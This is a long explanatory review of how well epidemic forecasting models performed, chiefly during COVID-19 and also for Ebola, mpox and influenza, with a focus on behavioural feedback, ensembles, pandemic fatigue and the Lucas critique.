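In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams. The organisers asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) reports that most teams relied on some assumption about what governments and the public would do. Seven of the 28 models evaluated explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Many of the forecasts were therefore closer to scenarios, although the hub scored them all as forecasts.

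Rahmandad and colleagues, the team behind SEIRb, used the hub to look for features that accurate models shared. They collected 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths, made with 61 models between 13 April 2020 and 29 March 2021. The forecasts covered 57 places, mostly states, one to 20 weeks ahead. The researchers sorted the models by type and compared their errors with those of a "no change" forecast for the same place, date and number of weeks ahead. Without this comparison, a team that mainly forecast quiet months in small states would have looked skilful.

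On average, errors grew by 8% for each extra week ahead. If that growth compounds, the error in a 20-week forecast is about four times that in a one-week forecast. Cramer and colleagues found a similar ratio, between 2.9 and 4, for the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state. They also found a much steeper rise at the start, with 76% more error at four weeks than at one. However, they scored ranges as well as central forecasts, and studied a different set of models over a longer period.

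About half of the hub's modelling groups used compartmental models such as SEIR. Another 38% used statistical or machine-learning models, which extend patterns in past data without representing infection. These were more accurate than most compartmental models when forecasting up to four or five weeks ahead, but less accurate beyond that. A curve fitted closely to recent deaths will usually be about right for the next week, but it doesn't represent how many people are still susceptible or the time between infection and death.

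The exceptions were compartmental models that used state resetting. They had the lowest average errors at both short and long range. State resetting means correcting the model's current number of infections before making a forecast. Suppose a state has had ten deaths a day and 0.5% of infections are fatal. About 2,000 people a day must have caught the virus some three weeks earlier. If reported cases have halved since then, about 1,000 people a day are now catching it. A simulation that started in March may have drifted to 3,000 a day, and without a correction, every forecast would start three times too high.

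Rahmandad and colleagues could identify only one model on the hub, IHME's, in which behaviour responded to the simulated epidemic. It switched restrictions on and off according to projected deaths. There may have been others, because some teams had published only a few lines about their methods. Several of the more accurate teams estimated past transmission from mobility and policy data, then made an assumption about the future, for example that current restrictions would continue or that R would return to 1.

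These comparisons cannot show that any one feature made forecasts better. Teams that reset their models may have been more skilled in other ways, as Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge. Cramer and colleagues point out that the hub never asked teams to submit the same model with and without a given feature, which would show whether that feature improved forecasts.

### SEIRb with and without feedback

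Rahmandad and colleagues ran that experiment with SEIRb, a model that combines the features that looked promising on the hub: a compartmental structure, state resetting, a small effect of weather, and transmission that falls as people perceive a greater risk of death. It has no age groups, hospitals, vaccines, variants or travel between states, and it uses no mobility data.

The researchers fitted the model separately to 53 states and territories on 46 weekly dates between May 2020 and March 2021, using only the deaths and cases recorded before each date. They projected deaths for the next 20 weeks, then repeated the exercise with one feature removed. This gave 46,116 comparisons with recorded deaths for each version. Their benchmark was the median of all the models' forecasts, which is usually hard to beat.

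| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full SEIRb | Better than the median of all models |
| Without behavioural feedback | Worse than the median of all models, and worse than most individual models |
| Without state resetting | Worse at first, but no different beyond eight weeks |
| Without weather | Somewhat worse, mainly at long range |

Feedback made the largest difference. Compared with the hub's individual models, SEIRb ranked in the top ten for short-range forecasts and second beyond five weeks. The other leading long-range models were IHME's and one by Youyang Gu, an independent data scientist. As far as Rahmandad and colleagues could tell, Gu's model had no feedback, so long-range forecasts could be good without it if the forecaster made sensible assumptions about how transmission would change.

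About half of the models forecast only four weeks ahead, and only a handful regularly forecast more than 12 weeks ahead. Ranking second beyond five weeks is therefore less impressive than ranking second among all 61 models would have been.

As in Pant and colleagues' study, the baseline was weak, because without feedback SEIRb's transmission could change only with the weather. Few forecasters would have used such a model by late 2020. A more demanding comparison would replace the feedback with a transmission rate that follows recent data and then drifts towards the level at which R is 1, regardless of deaths. Some hub teams did something similar, and SEIRb beat nearly all of them beyond five weeks, but their models differed from SEIRb in many other ways.

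Rahmandad and colleagues also caution that they built SEIRb after the events it predicts. They fitted it only to data available on each forecast date, but they already knew that the United States had had several waves and that people had relaxed between them. A team choosing a model in May 2020 could not have known this.

The 46,116 comparisons are also far from independent. The American epidemic rose in most states in the autumn of 2020 and fell in the new year, so a model that happened to predict this wave correctly would score well in dozens of states for many weeks.

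The last forecasts date from March 2021, before the Delta variant and before vaccination had much effect on deaths. The researchers expect that SEIRb would need more detail to represent both. They scored only the central forecasts, not the ranges, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. In Cramer and colleagues' evaluation of forecasts up to four weeks ahead, IHME's 95% ranges contained the outcome only 59% of the time.

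### Why "no change" is hard to beat

A baseline that predicted deaths would stay at last week's level was more accurate than many of the hub's models. Rahmandad and colleagues argue that it did well because it crudely captured the behavioural feedback that most models left out. If fear pulls Rt towards 1, infections neither grow nor shrink for long, so "no change" is a reasonable forecast.

The baseline's success has a simpler explanation, which does not depend on fear. Suppose a state has 100 deaths a week and deaths are growing by 20% a week. A model that extends this growth for eight weeks predicts 430 deaths a week. If the growth stops after three weeks, deaths level off at 173 a week, so the baseline's forecast of 100 is wrong by 73 and the model's is wrong by 257. Lockdowns, immunity or warmer weather could also have stopped the growth, so the baseline's success is weak evidence for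 feedback.

How well a baseline performs also depends on the period studied. In Bracher and colleagues' study of Germany, the "no change" baseline did well partly because cases were level for about half of the ten weeks. This baseline cannot predict the start of a wave, when a warning would be most useful.

If SEIRb's formula adds anything to the general idea that epidemics level off, SEIRb has to beat the baseline, and it did so even 20 weeks ahead. But the best models' lead over the baseline stopped growing after about 12 weeks, so there is probably a limit to how much even a good model can add that far ahead.

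### Predicting Europe's second wave from its first

Frimpong and Bauch (2026), in *Pandemic waves as the outcome of coupled behaviour and disease dynamics*, tested behavioural feedback on a single long forecast. They fitted two models to data from spring 2020 in 13 European countries, then used them to predict the second wave that autumn. One was a plain SIR model with seasonality, and the other, SIRx, also distinguished people who take precautions from those who don't. People in SIRx copy one another, and more of them take precautions when cases rise or when precautions are less of a burden.

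The plain model fitted the first wave better than SIRx in nine of the 13 countries, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom. But SIRx's predictions for the second wave were closer to recorded cases in all 13. On average, the plain model predicted a peak about 14 times as high as the real one, while SIRx predicted one 2.5 times as high.

In the plain model, only immunity or the season could have caused the decline in cases after the spring. Since the model went on to predict an enormous autumn wave, most simulated people must still have been susceptible, and much of the decline must have come from the summer season. When the simulated summer ended, nothing in the model slowed the spread. In SIRx, rising cases led people to take precautions again, and the wave stayed smaller.

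This result clearly shows that a model can fit past data better than another and still forecast worse. It is less convincing as a measure of what feedback contributes, because Frimpong and Bauch fitted the plain model only to case counts but fitted SIRx to the Oxford stringency index as well. The index measures how strict a government's restrictions are, and some of the improvement may come from that extra information. It also describes rules rather than what people did, so the "behaviour" in SIRx is at least partly government policy.

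SIRx failed to reproduce the restrictions in Belarus and Finland, where it predicted nobody would take precautions. Without precautions, its results should have been much like the plain model's, yet they came closer to recorded cases in both countries. Something other than feedback, such as different estimates of how contagious the virus was, must have helped there and could have helped elsewhere.

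Neither model predicted the timing of the peak well. SIRx came within a week of the correct day in Austria, Belarus and the Netherlands, and the plain model did so in Belgium, Ireland and Portugal. SIRx's average error across all 13 countries was only five days because early and late predictions cancelled out. Its 95% ranges usually contained the true date, unlike the plain model's, but they were too wide to be much use for planning.

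### Formulas against mobility data

*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) tested two behavioural formulas against phone data for the first COVID-19 wave in Bogotá, Chicago, Jakarta, London, Madrid, New York, Rio de Janeiro, Santiago and the South African province of Gauteng.

All three of their models are SEIR models with ten age groups, and they differ only in how behaviour enters:

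- The mobility model reduces contacts according to Google's data on visits to shops, workplaces and other places. It squares the remaining share of visits, to allow for those places being emptier.
- The risk-averse model adds a compartment of susceptible people who take precautions. More people enter it when reported deaths rise, and they leave faster when more of those around them are carefree or have recovered.
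- The adjusted-risk model divides everyone's risk of infection by a number that grows with both recent and cumulative deaths, much like Weitz and colleagues' formula with long memory.

For each forecast, the team fitted every model to weekly deaths by approximate Bayesian computation, keeping the best 1,000 of a million runs and giving recent weeks more weight. They projected the next four weeks, moved forward a week and repeated the process. These were the results for all nine places together:

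| Model | Median score relative to "no change" | Forecasts better than "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse compartment | 0.64 | Nearly 70% |
| Mobility data | 0.67 | 60% |
| Adjusted risk | 0.83 | 58% |

Overall, the risk-averse model performed slightly but statistically significantly better than the mobility model, though the results varied widely between places. The mobility model was significantly better in Chicago, London and New York, while the risk-averse model was significantly better in Bogotá, Gauteng and Madrid. In the other three places, the difference was not statistically significant.

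One reason a formula could do as well as measurements of what people did is that Gozzi and colleagues had to hold mobility at its last value for all four weeks. The mobility version had the same limitation in the test of GABLE.

Mobility can also be a poor guide to infection. In Bogotá and Gauteng, movement fell sharply in March 2020, but cases and deaths kept rising. The mobility model treated this drop in movement as a fall in transmission and put Rt below 1 as early as March or April, months too soon. In Bogotá, its forecasts were significantly worse than "no change". Phone data are also scarcer and often less reliable in poorer countries, so a formula may be most useful where modellers have the least information about behaviour.

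Which formula a model used mattered more than whether it used a formula or data. The two formula-based models scored 0.64 and 0.83, and the mobility model was close behind the better one. Gozzi and colleagues think the risk-averse model did well because it can produce a wider variety of epidemic curves. Its cautious people also keep a fixed share of their normal risk. This prevents the near-zero transmission that the adjusted-risk formula can produce when deaths are very high. In Rio de Janeiro, the adjusted-risk model did significantly worse than "no change", so adding feedback does not always improve a forecast.

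The models also produced different estimates of how transmissible the virus was. In Santiago, the mobility model estimated an R0 of 4.2, while the two formulas gave 1.9 and 1.8. Accurate forecasts do not show which estimate is right, for the same reason that a good fit does not.

All three models include behaviour, so comparing them cannot show what happens when a modeller leaves it out. The closest test is in the paper's supplement, which compares the models with two methods that fit growth curves to past deaths. The behavioural models were consistently better. But growth curves leave out infection and immunity as well as behaviour, so the result doesn't show which omission made their forecasts worse. Gozzi and colleagues could have isolated the effect of behaviour by running their own SEIR model with constant contacts, as Rahmandad and colleagues did.

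The three models' forecasts also used death counts as recorded years later, after any corrections. This probably made all three look more accurate by about the same amount. It matters little when comparing the models with one another, but their lead over a "no change" forecast might have been smaller in real time.

### Whether ensembles and fresh data are enough

Many forecasters would say they don't need a theory of behaviour, because they can combine several models and update them every week. The evidence largely supports this view for forecasts of the next few weeks.

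An ensemble is a forecast made by combining others. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that the American hub came to use the median of all submitted forecasts. If five models predict 80, 90, 100, 130 and 400 deaths, the ensemble predicts 100, and would do so even if the highest forecast were much higher. Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts made one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to October 2021, relative to a baseline that predicts no change and scores 1, with lower scores being better. The hub's ensemble scored 0.61 and the best individual models 0.63 and 0.64, while ten of the 28 models, including the baseline, scored 1 or worse. The ensemble was rarely the most accurate model in a given week and state, but it was the only one to beat the baseline in every location.

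*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* reports consistently strong ensemble forecasts in a project covering 32 countries. In Germany and Poland, the ensemble performed well but was not clearly better than the best individual models. Gozzi and colleagues found that averaging their three models usually gave better forecasts than any single one. An ensemble can include models with behavioural feedback, so forecasters can use both.

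The type of model also seems to matter little at short range. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* compared 47 models from the European hub between March 2021 and March 2023. It found little systematic difference between types after adjusting for how difficult each forecast was, although some types had seemed better before the adjustment. For seasonal influenza, statistical models have done slightly better than models of transmission, according to *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting*. The American hub now asks for forecasts of hospital admissions no more than three weeks ahead, and *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* lists two statistical methods and one model based on the reproduction number among its top performers.

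The delay between infection and death explains much of this. Deaths in the next two weeks depend mostly on how many people are already infected, and recent data are the best guide to that. By week five, most deaths will come from infections that have not happened yet, so the forecast depends on how people behave in the meantime. On the American hub, the statistical models lost their lead at about this point.

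If this explanation is right, behaviour should matter sooner for measures that follow infection more quickly. In Germany and Poland, several models beat a forecast of no change for deaths up to three or four weeks ahead, but for confirmed cases almost none beat it by much beyond one or two weeks. GABLE's advantage in forecasting French hospital admissions also began at two weeks. The delay would produce this order, but the forecasts differed in other ways too, since testing rules changed and affected case counts more than deaths.

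Even in short-range forecasts, adding more models to an ensemble won't remove errors that most of them share, because a median only removes errors that differ from model to model. Cramer and colleagues found that the hub's models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. During the waves they studied in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Models that extend the current trend would make these mistakes, whereas a model in which people react to rising deaths should at least predict that the trend will turn.

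That is an argument for feedback, but scoring models only at turning points would be a bad way to test it. Cramer and colleagues warn that such a test would reward a model that always predicts dramatic changes, even in the many weeks when little changes. Rahmandad and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because it includes all weeks.

People can sometimes anticipate a change in trend without a mathematical model. One entry in the German and Polish study averaged the predictions of experts and non-experts, who drew on whatever they knew. It did well just after trends changed, perhaps because the participants had heard about new restrictions before the effects appeared in the data. News of restrictions is also a kind of fresh data, but it helps only after governments have announced them.

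Weekly updates are little help with decisions that must be made months ahead, such as training intensive-care staff or choosing where to run a vaccine trial. In forecasts several months ahead, SEIRb beat the median of all models with feedback but not without it. This is the best direct evidence that feedback helps, but it comes from one model, one country and less than a year of forecasts.

### The missing test of agent-based models

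Almost all of this evidence comes from compartmental models, including SEIRb, SIRx and Gozzi and colleagues' three models. Only two of the American hub's models tracked individuals, and only one of those forecast deaths. Rahmandad and colleagues classified that model as "other", and a single example cannot support a conclusion about agent-based models.

The German and Polish study included two agent-based models, both of which forecast the epidemic in Poland in real time. Their weighted interval scores for weekly deaths were very different:

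| Forecast | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MOCOS (agent-based) | 147 | 272 |
| Median ensemble | 148 | 289 |
| "No change" | 275 | 529 |
| ICM (agent-based) | 672 | 1,237 |

MOCOS, a simulation based on census data with contact tracing, testing and quarantine, did as well as the ensemble. The other model, from the University of Warsaw, did more than twice as badly as a "no change" forecast, partly because its team missed some weeks and the organisers filled each gap with the worst score any other forecast had received. The comparison shows that an agent-based model can compete at short range, but it doesn't test whether behavioural feedback improves forecasts. Bracher and colleagues' summaries of the two models mention official measures and travel between cities, but no response by the agents to rising deaths.

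The same study gives one reason to think that individual detail could help. In December 2020, most models predicted too few deaths in Germany. Total cases had been level for weeks, but infections were still increasing among the oldest people, who were the most likely to die. Most of the models did not include age. Agent-based models normally do, although compartmental models can also include it by using age groups.

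Researchers have also used agent-based models to simulate outbreaks for other models to forecast. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* tests 14 statistical and compartmental methods on epidemics simulated with Covasim, an agent-based model of COVID-19. For 7- and 14-day forecasts, every method was the best at some point and the worst at another. Simulation makes it easy to test forecasting methods on many different epidemics, but this does not test whether Covasim itself can predict a real one.

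Kitson and colleagues designed their simulation of fear among 322 million Americans to study how fear affects the size of an epidemic and the number of waves, not to make forecasts. Testing whether their agents' fear improves predictions would require running the simulation with and without it, week after week, and comparing the results with recorded deaths. Computing time is a serious obstacle, because Gozzi and colleagues' million runs per forecast are feasible for a compartmental model but not for a simulation that tracks every person in the United States.

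## Whether the response holds in later waves and other epidemics

A response function fitted to one wave can forecast the next only if people keep reacting to a given number of deaths in the same way. This is doubtful, because people tire of staying at home, get used to bad news and get vaccinated, and governments change their policies.

In the earlier plateau example, with an R0 of 2.5 and an α of 0.3, Rt reached 1 at five deaths per million per day. If people become half as sensitive, α falls to 0.15 and the plateau rises to (2.5 − 1)/0.15, or ten deaths per million per day. People still cut their contacts by 60%, but it takes twice as many deaths to make them do so. Heinlein and De Domenico derived the same rule for infections from different equations. A forecaster who missed the change would still predict long-run contacts correctly, but would predict only half the deaths at the plateau.

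### Fatigue

*Behavioral dynamics of COVID-19* (Rahmandad, Lim and Sterman, 2021) includes weariness in its model of 92 countries. People in the model cut their contacts as they perceive a greater risk of death, but they respond less if they have already been cutting contacts for a long time. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Behavioral dynamics of COVID-19*, the model keeps a running average of contacts over roughly the past 100 days, with recent days counting most. The lower this average, the less people respond to a given risk. Each country has its own "strength of adherence fatigue", which averaged 1.24.

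A simplified version multiplies α by the running average raised to the power of that strength. If contacts drop to 40% of normal and stay there, the running average is 62% after 100 days, and a given number of deaths has 55% of its original effect. The plateau rises from five deaths per million per day to about nine. If people then live normally for a summer, both the average and their sensitivity recover.

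Rahmandad, Lim and Sterman estimated that without fatigue, the 92 countries would have had 47% fewer cases by 22 December 2020. Vaccines cannot explain the weaker response, since hardly anyone had received one by then. But the team had no data on behaviour, so they inferred fatigue from cases and deaths. Their measure of contacts also combines public caution with government policy, so some of the fatigue may have been governments' reluctance to close schools again. Rypdal and colleagues, who attributed Europe's second waves to fatigue, also worked from case counts.

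The estimates are also probably less certain than they look. When Rahmandad, Lim and Sterman tested their method on artificial epidemics, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

Studies that measured behaviour disagree about pandemic fatigue. Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin (2022), in *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions*, followed Italians' movements from November 2020 to May 2021, when each region's rules depended on its level of risk. They found signs of fatigue under the stricter rules. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* reports mostly stable adherence among 20,475 people in the Netherlands between December 2020 and March 2022.

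The difference may come from what the researchers measured. The Dutch participants answered questions about distancing, crowds, masks on public transport, and testing and staying at home when ill. Some of these take little effort once they become habits, whereas staying in every evening remains a sacrifice. The Dutch surveys also began nine months into the pandemic, too late to detect an early decline. In the same surveys, adherence responded less to the severity of the epidemic than public support did, which is another finding that a simple fear model does not easily explain.

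### Getting used to the numbers

People may also react less because they have become used to the numbers. In Heinlein and De Domenico's model, the rate at which people start taking precautions is proportional to reported cases multiplied by (t + 1)^a, where t is the number of days since the start and a is negative. If a is −1, a given number of cases has a tenth as much effect on day 99 as on day 9. Unlike fatigue in the 92-country model, this loss is permanent, so a summer with few cases would not restore people's sensitivity.

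Heinlein and De Domenico fitted the model to visits to shops and leisure venues in nine European countries from March to December 2020. It reproduced the first fall in visits almost exactly and the second more roughly. In Germany it missed an abrupt drop after the government tightened restrictions on 16 December. They suggest that voluntary caution was more important early in the pandemic, when the fit was better.

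Changes in testing could produce some of the same pattern. If tests detected one infection in 20 in March and one in four in November, people who reacted the same way to the true number of infections in both months would seem only one-fifth as sensitive to reported cases in November.

In some of Heinlein and De Domenico's simulations, a population that was more alarmed at the start ended up with more infections. Its caution kept the first wave small, which left enough susceptible people for a second wave after the alarm had faded.

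### Vaccines and national differences

Once people are vaccinated, a response function based on cases fails sooner than one based on deaths. If vaccines cut the share of infections that are fatal from 0.7% to 0.07%, five deaths per million people per day correspond to about 7,100 infections instead of 714. People who respond to deaths would then tolerate ten times as many infections without any change in α, while a function fitted to cases in 2020 would wrongly predict that they stay at home. α may also fall, because vaccinated people have less reason to fear the deaths they see in the news. In their commentary, Rahmandad and colleagues list vaccines, treatments and a greater tolerance of risk among the factors that end the response and turn an epidemic disease into an ordinary one.

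*A COVID-19 model incorporating variants, vaccination, waning immunity, and population behavior* fits two years of cases in Germany, India, Japan, South Africa and the United States by dividing the period into phases and giving the population a new level of caution in each. This makes it easier to fit the past, but a forecaster would have to guess when the next phase begins.

Differences between countries are larger still. Rahmandad and colleagues report that responsiveness to deaths varied about a hundredfold between communities. The true range may be narrower, since modellers infer responsiveness partly from the deaths it is supposed to explain. Even with a tenfold range, a value fitted in one country would be nearly useless in another.

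Comparing countries can make people's response to infections and deaths look like the opposite of what it is. *Using machine learning to identify important predictors of COVID-19 infection prevention behaviors* reports that people took fewer precautions in countries with more infections and deaths. The researchers think the most likely reason is that carelessness led to more infections. To learn how people respond to deaths, a modeller therefore has to follow the same population over time.

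### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made a more general version of this objection in 1976. Governments were using statistical models of the economy to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that the relationships in these models reflected decisions people had made under the old policies, and that people would decide differently under new ones. For example, if unemployment has usually been low when inflation was high, a government might try to create jobs by allowing more inflation. But once workers expect prices to rise faster, they demand higher wages, and the old relationship between inflation and unemployment no longer holds.

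A contact rate measured in February describes people who had no reason to stay at home, so a model with fixed contacts is an extreme case of the problem. A fitted response function allows for people's fear but still assumes that α will stay the same when policy changes. In practice, α often includes the effect of policy. D'Agnese and colleagues found that 67% of the COVID-19 models they reviewed treated behaviour change as purely voluntary, and only 24% explicitly recognised both voluntary and compulsory changes.

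Suppose α is 0.3, of which 0.2 comes from people's own caution and 0.1 from restrictions that ministers impose as deaths rise. If the ministers then promise never to impose restrictions again and people behave as before, α falls to 0.2 and the plateau rises from 5 to 7.5 deaths per million per day. But people might become more careful because they can no longer rely on the government, which would keep the plateau closer to 5. They might also take the promise as a sign that the danger has passed, which would raise it above 7.5. Data from before the promise cannot show which of these will happen.

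Lucas wanted economists to model things that policy does not alter, such as people's preferences, and to work out behaviour from those. Models whose agents weigh infection against income do this. They have an advantage over a fitted α because, if a government introduces sick pay, their agents can afford to stay at home more often, even if nobody had sick pay when the modeller built them.

Modelling people's preferences only partly solves the problem, because fatigue and habituation may change those preferences, and modellers often have to estimate them from what people did under earlier policies. Expectations are also difficult to model. Nemati Fard and colleagues' agents assume that current conditions will last, so news of a vaccine due in three months would not affect them, though it would give real people a good reason to keep taking precautions a little longer.

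### Ebola in 2014

The Ebola epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone tests whether behaviour change matters outside COVID-19. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* lists several projections from the summer and autumn of 2014:

| Projection | Cases |
|---|---|
| Montserrado county, Liberia, worst case | 170,000 |
| The same county with much greater control efforts | 40,000 |
| Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 | 550,000 |
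| Worst case for the rest of 2014, made in August | 80,000 or more |

*Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) gives totals of 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths for the whole epidemic. The vast majority of people were still susceptible when it ended, so population immunity had not stopped it. The CDC had projected 550,000 cases, but its own account, *Ebola in West Africa*, describes the model as showing what would happen if the trend up to August continued unabated. The projection was therefore a scenario, and Chowell and colleagues recommend treating any early projection beyond a few weeks as one.

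The trend did not continue, partly because aid agencies and governments opened treatment units, isolated patients and organised safe burials. Fast, Mekaru and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County*, tried to separate the effect of treatment beds from that of behaviour. They simulated all 276,863 residents of Lofa, a rural county in Liberia, with an average of eight close contacts each, and used the county's actual number of treatment beds.

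When they fitted the model to June and July and assumed no change in behaviour, half the runs produced at least 13,411 reported cases by 1 November, whereas the county reported 623. When they fitted the same model to the whole outbreak, no set of values they tried matched both the rise and the decline. The fit became very good once the model included residents growing more aware of the disease and, as a result, seeking treatment sooner, burying the dead safely and avoiding risky contact.

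So the beds alone were probably not enough, particularly as Fast and colleagues generously assumed that patients in treatment units infected nobody. But awareness in their model rises because of a public campaign that starts on day 42, and does not depend on the number of deaths. The campaign met resistance and even violence at first. People in Lofa changed their behaviour voluntarily, but an official campaign persuaded them to, so we can't tell from the study how they would have responded to fear alone.

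Funerals provide more direct evidence that habits changed. *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change* cites a study of people who caught Ebola after exposure at a funeral. Of those who answered a question about touching the body, 65% said they had, and the proportion fell significantly after October 2014. Ebola's R0 was only between 1.2 and 2.2, so cutting transmission by 17% to 55% was enough to stop the epidemic from growing.

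The early models left out the clustering of infections within families as well as changes in behaviour. Chowell and colleagues point out that most Ebola patients were at home for four or five days before going to hospital, and more than 70% of infections may have been between members of the same family or extended family. Such clustering slows an epidemic even if nobody changes their behaviour. In the Guinean district of Guéckédou, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention. Chowell and colleagues attribute this to a combination of clustering and changed behaviour, whose effects cannot be distinguished using case counts. An agent-based model of Liberia with realistic households reproduced the early slowdown, so individual detail explained some of the slowing that a modeller might have attributed to fear.

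### Mpox and influenza

Mpox spread internationally in 2022, mainly through sex between men. About half of the gay and bisexual men surveyed in the United States that August said they had reduced their number of sexual partners or one-off encounters because of the outbreak. Health agencies and community groups had advised this, but no law required it. Vaccination was under way by then, so the fall in cases that followed cannot be credited to behaviour alone.

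Modellers of COVID-19 made behaviour depend on deaths, but very few Americans died of mpox, so the same approach would have predicted almost no response. Men changed their behaviour because of cases, the prospect of a painful illness, or the advice.

The 2009 influenza pandemic prompted a much weaker response on at least one measure. Badham, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating with Multiple Criteria*, used surveys of hand hygiene in Hong Kong. About 65% of people were already practising it at the start, and the share rose to about 70% before falling below its original level. Hand hygiene takes little effort and was already common, so these figures may understate how far people changed their social lives.

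If people respond to deaths, they would react weakly to a mild virus. Suppose there are 1,000 infections per million people per day and α is 0.3. If 0.7% of infections are fatal, seven people per million die each day and contacts fall by 68%. If only 0.02% are fatal, as might happen with a mild influenza, 0.2 people per million die each day and contacts fall by 6%. The formula therefore implies roughly the contrast seen between influenza and COVID-19, so that contrast is not evidence against it.

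### The failure of TELL ME

TELL ME was a European research project on how health agencies should communicate during an influenza pandemic. It ended in January 2015, and one of its products was an agent-based model, described by Badham and Gilbert (2015), in *TELL ME Design*. Each agent takes a precaution if

(attitude weight × attitude) + (norms weight × share of neighbours taking it) + (threat weight × perceived threat)

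reaches a threshold, and stops if the total falls below it. Perceived threat depends on recent cases nearby.

In the version that fitted best, the weights are 0.35 for attitude, 0.1 for neighbours' behaviour and 0.55 for perceived threat, and the threshold is 0.25. Suppose 65% of an agent's neighbours wash their hands carefully. An agent with an attitude of 0.75 scores 0.33 without any perceived threat, so it washes its hands carefully even when there is no epidemic. An agent with an attitude of 0.4 scores only 0.21, and starts once its perceived threat passes about 0.08.

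The rule draws on three established psychological theories, and Heinlein and De Domenico report that experts had considered the model's results "realistic". Badham and colleagues then compared the model with the Hong Kong data. They ran 813 combinations of settings ten times each and judged them on overall error and on the height and timing of the peak in precautions. Very different settings fitted about equally well. But in Hong Kong precautions peaked before the epidemic did, and no combination reproduced that, with the best version getting the timing wrong by more than two months.

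The fault was in the behaviour rule, in which attitudes never change, threat rises only after cases appear nearby, and copying neighbours can only amplify a change that has already begun. Agents therefore cannot act on news of an approaching epidemic, as many Americans did in March 2020. Badham and colleagues concluded that they could not calibrate the model well enough to assess policy. The fit was reasonable when measured by overall error, so the problem would have been missed using that measure alone.

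TELL ME's developers treated it as a prototype. Barbrook-Johnson, Badham and Gilbert (2017), in *Uses of agent-based modeling for health communication*, argue that a model that cannot predict can still be useful for teaching, testing theories and deciding what data to collect. TELL ME revealed a gap in the theory. The danger is that people will use such a model for forecasts because its agents seem to behave sensibly.

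Martin-Lapoirie, d'Onofrio and colleagues (2023), in *Testing a simple and frugal model of health protective behaviour*, tested the rule again on COVID-19. They used 24,003 responses to 12 French surveys between May and November 2020, covering six precautions such as avoiding handshakes and staying at home. They replaced attitude with two beliefs, about how well precautions work and how hard they are, and local cases with national deaths. With the best settings, the rule's estimates were within about 5 to 10 percentage points of the share of people taking each precaution in every survey.

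For individuals, the rule was wrong 29% to 42% of the time. That is better than a coin toss, which would be wrong 50% of the time, but a coin toss is easy to beat. If 70% of people avoid handshakes, guessing that everyone does is wrong only 30% of the time. The error also varied from survey to survey, and Martin-Lapoirie and colleagues concluded that the settings do not stay constant. Errors about individuals matter less in a forecast of national deaths, where many cancel out, than in an agent-based model, where a nurse who goes to work and a pensioner who stays at home have different contacts and different chances of dying.

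### What a modeller can reuse

The safest assumption for a new epidemic is that many people will reduce the kinds of contact that put them at risk, as they did during COVID-19, Ebola and mpox. A forecast that assumes they will not is likely to be too high if it looks more than a few weeks ahead. Some other features of the response probably carry over as well. People become more cautious as they perceive more danger, but they keep some contact because they have families and jobs, and their caution can weaken over time.

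The cut needed to stop growth follows from R0 alone:

| Epidemic | R0 | Cut in transmission that brings Rt to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 2009 | 1.1 to 1.4 | 9% to 29% |
| Ebola, 2014 | 1.2 to 2.2 | 17% to 55% |
| COVID-19, running example | 2.5 | 60% |

Estimating how many people would die before contacts fell that far also requires a value for α, but the COVID-19 estimates of α vary so much between countries that they give only a wide starting range.

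The delays in people's response also need to be measured again. In the 92-country model, perceived risk took an average of 38 days to catch up with rising danger and 245 days to subside, but both figures varied widely between countries. Researchers also have to find out which signal people are watching and which contacts spread the disease, such as those at funerals, in offices or during sex. They could learn much of this from repeated surveys of the same people if, unlike Britain's CoMix, the surveys began before the first wave.

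## Forecasts that change behaviour, and the problem of predicting governments

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how people respond to deaths would also have to account for how people and governments respond to the forecast. Unlike a weather forecast, which has no effect on the weather, an epidemic forecast can change the outcome it predicts. A forecast of 1,000 deaths a week can persuade people to stay at home and ministers to close bars, and then fewer than 1,000 people die. A reassuring forecast can have the opposite effect.

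### Reacting to a forecast

Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, built this second loop into an SIR model. Each case initially infects ten others, so the virus is far more contagious than the original coronavirus. People move towards a target level of contact, at a speed the modeller sets:

target = 1 − 0.8 × I²

A target of 1 means normal contacts. In one version, I is the share of the population infected now. In the other, it is the share that an ordinary SIR model predicts will be infected at the peak, given today's contacts, so the forecast changes whenever contacts change.

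If people responded quickly, reacting to current infections lowered the peak by about 8%, and reacting to the forecast lowered it by about 12%. A slower response, taking ten time units (the average length of an infection), still achieved most of the benefit when people reacted to the forecast, but came too late to make a noticeable difference when they reacted to current infections.

The 12% follows from the formulas. With normal contacts, the forecast is that 67% of people will be infected at the peak, which lowers the target to 64% of normal contacts. At that level the forecast drops to 55%, so the target rises to 75%. Contacts settle at 72% of normal and the forecast peak at 59%, which is 12% lower than the original forecast.

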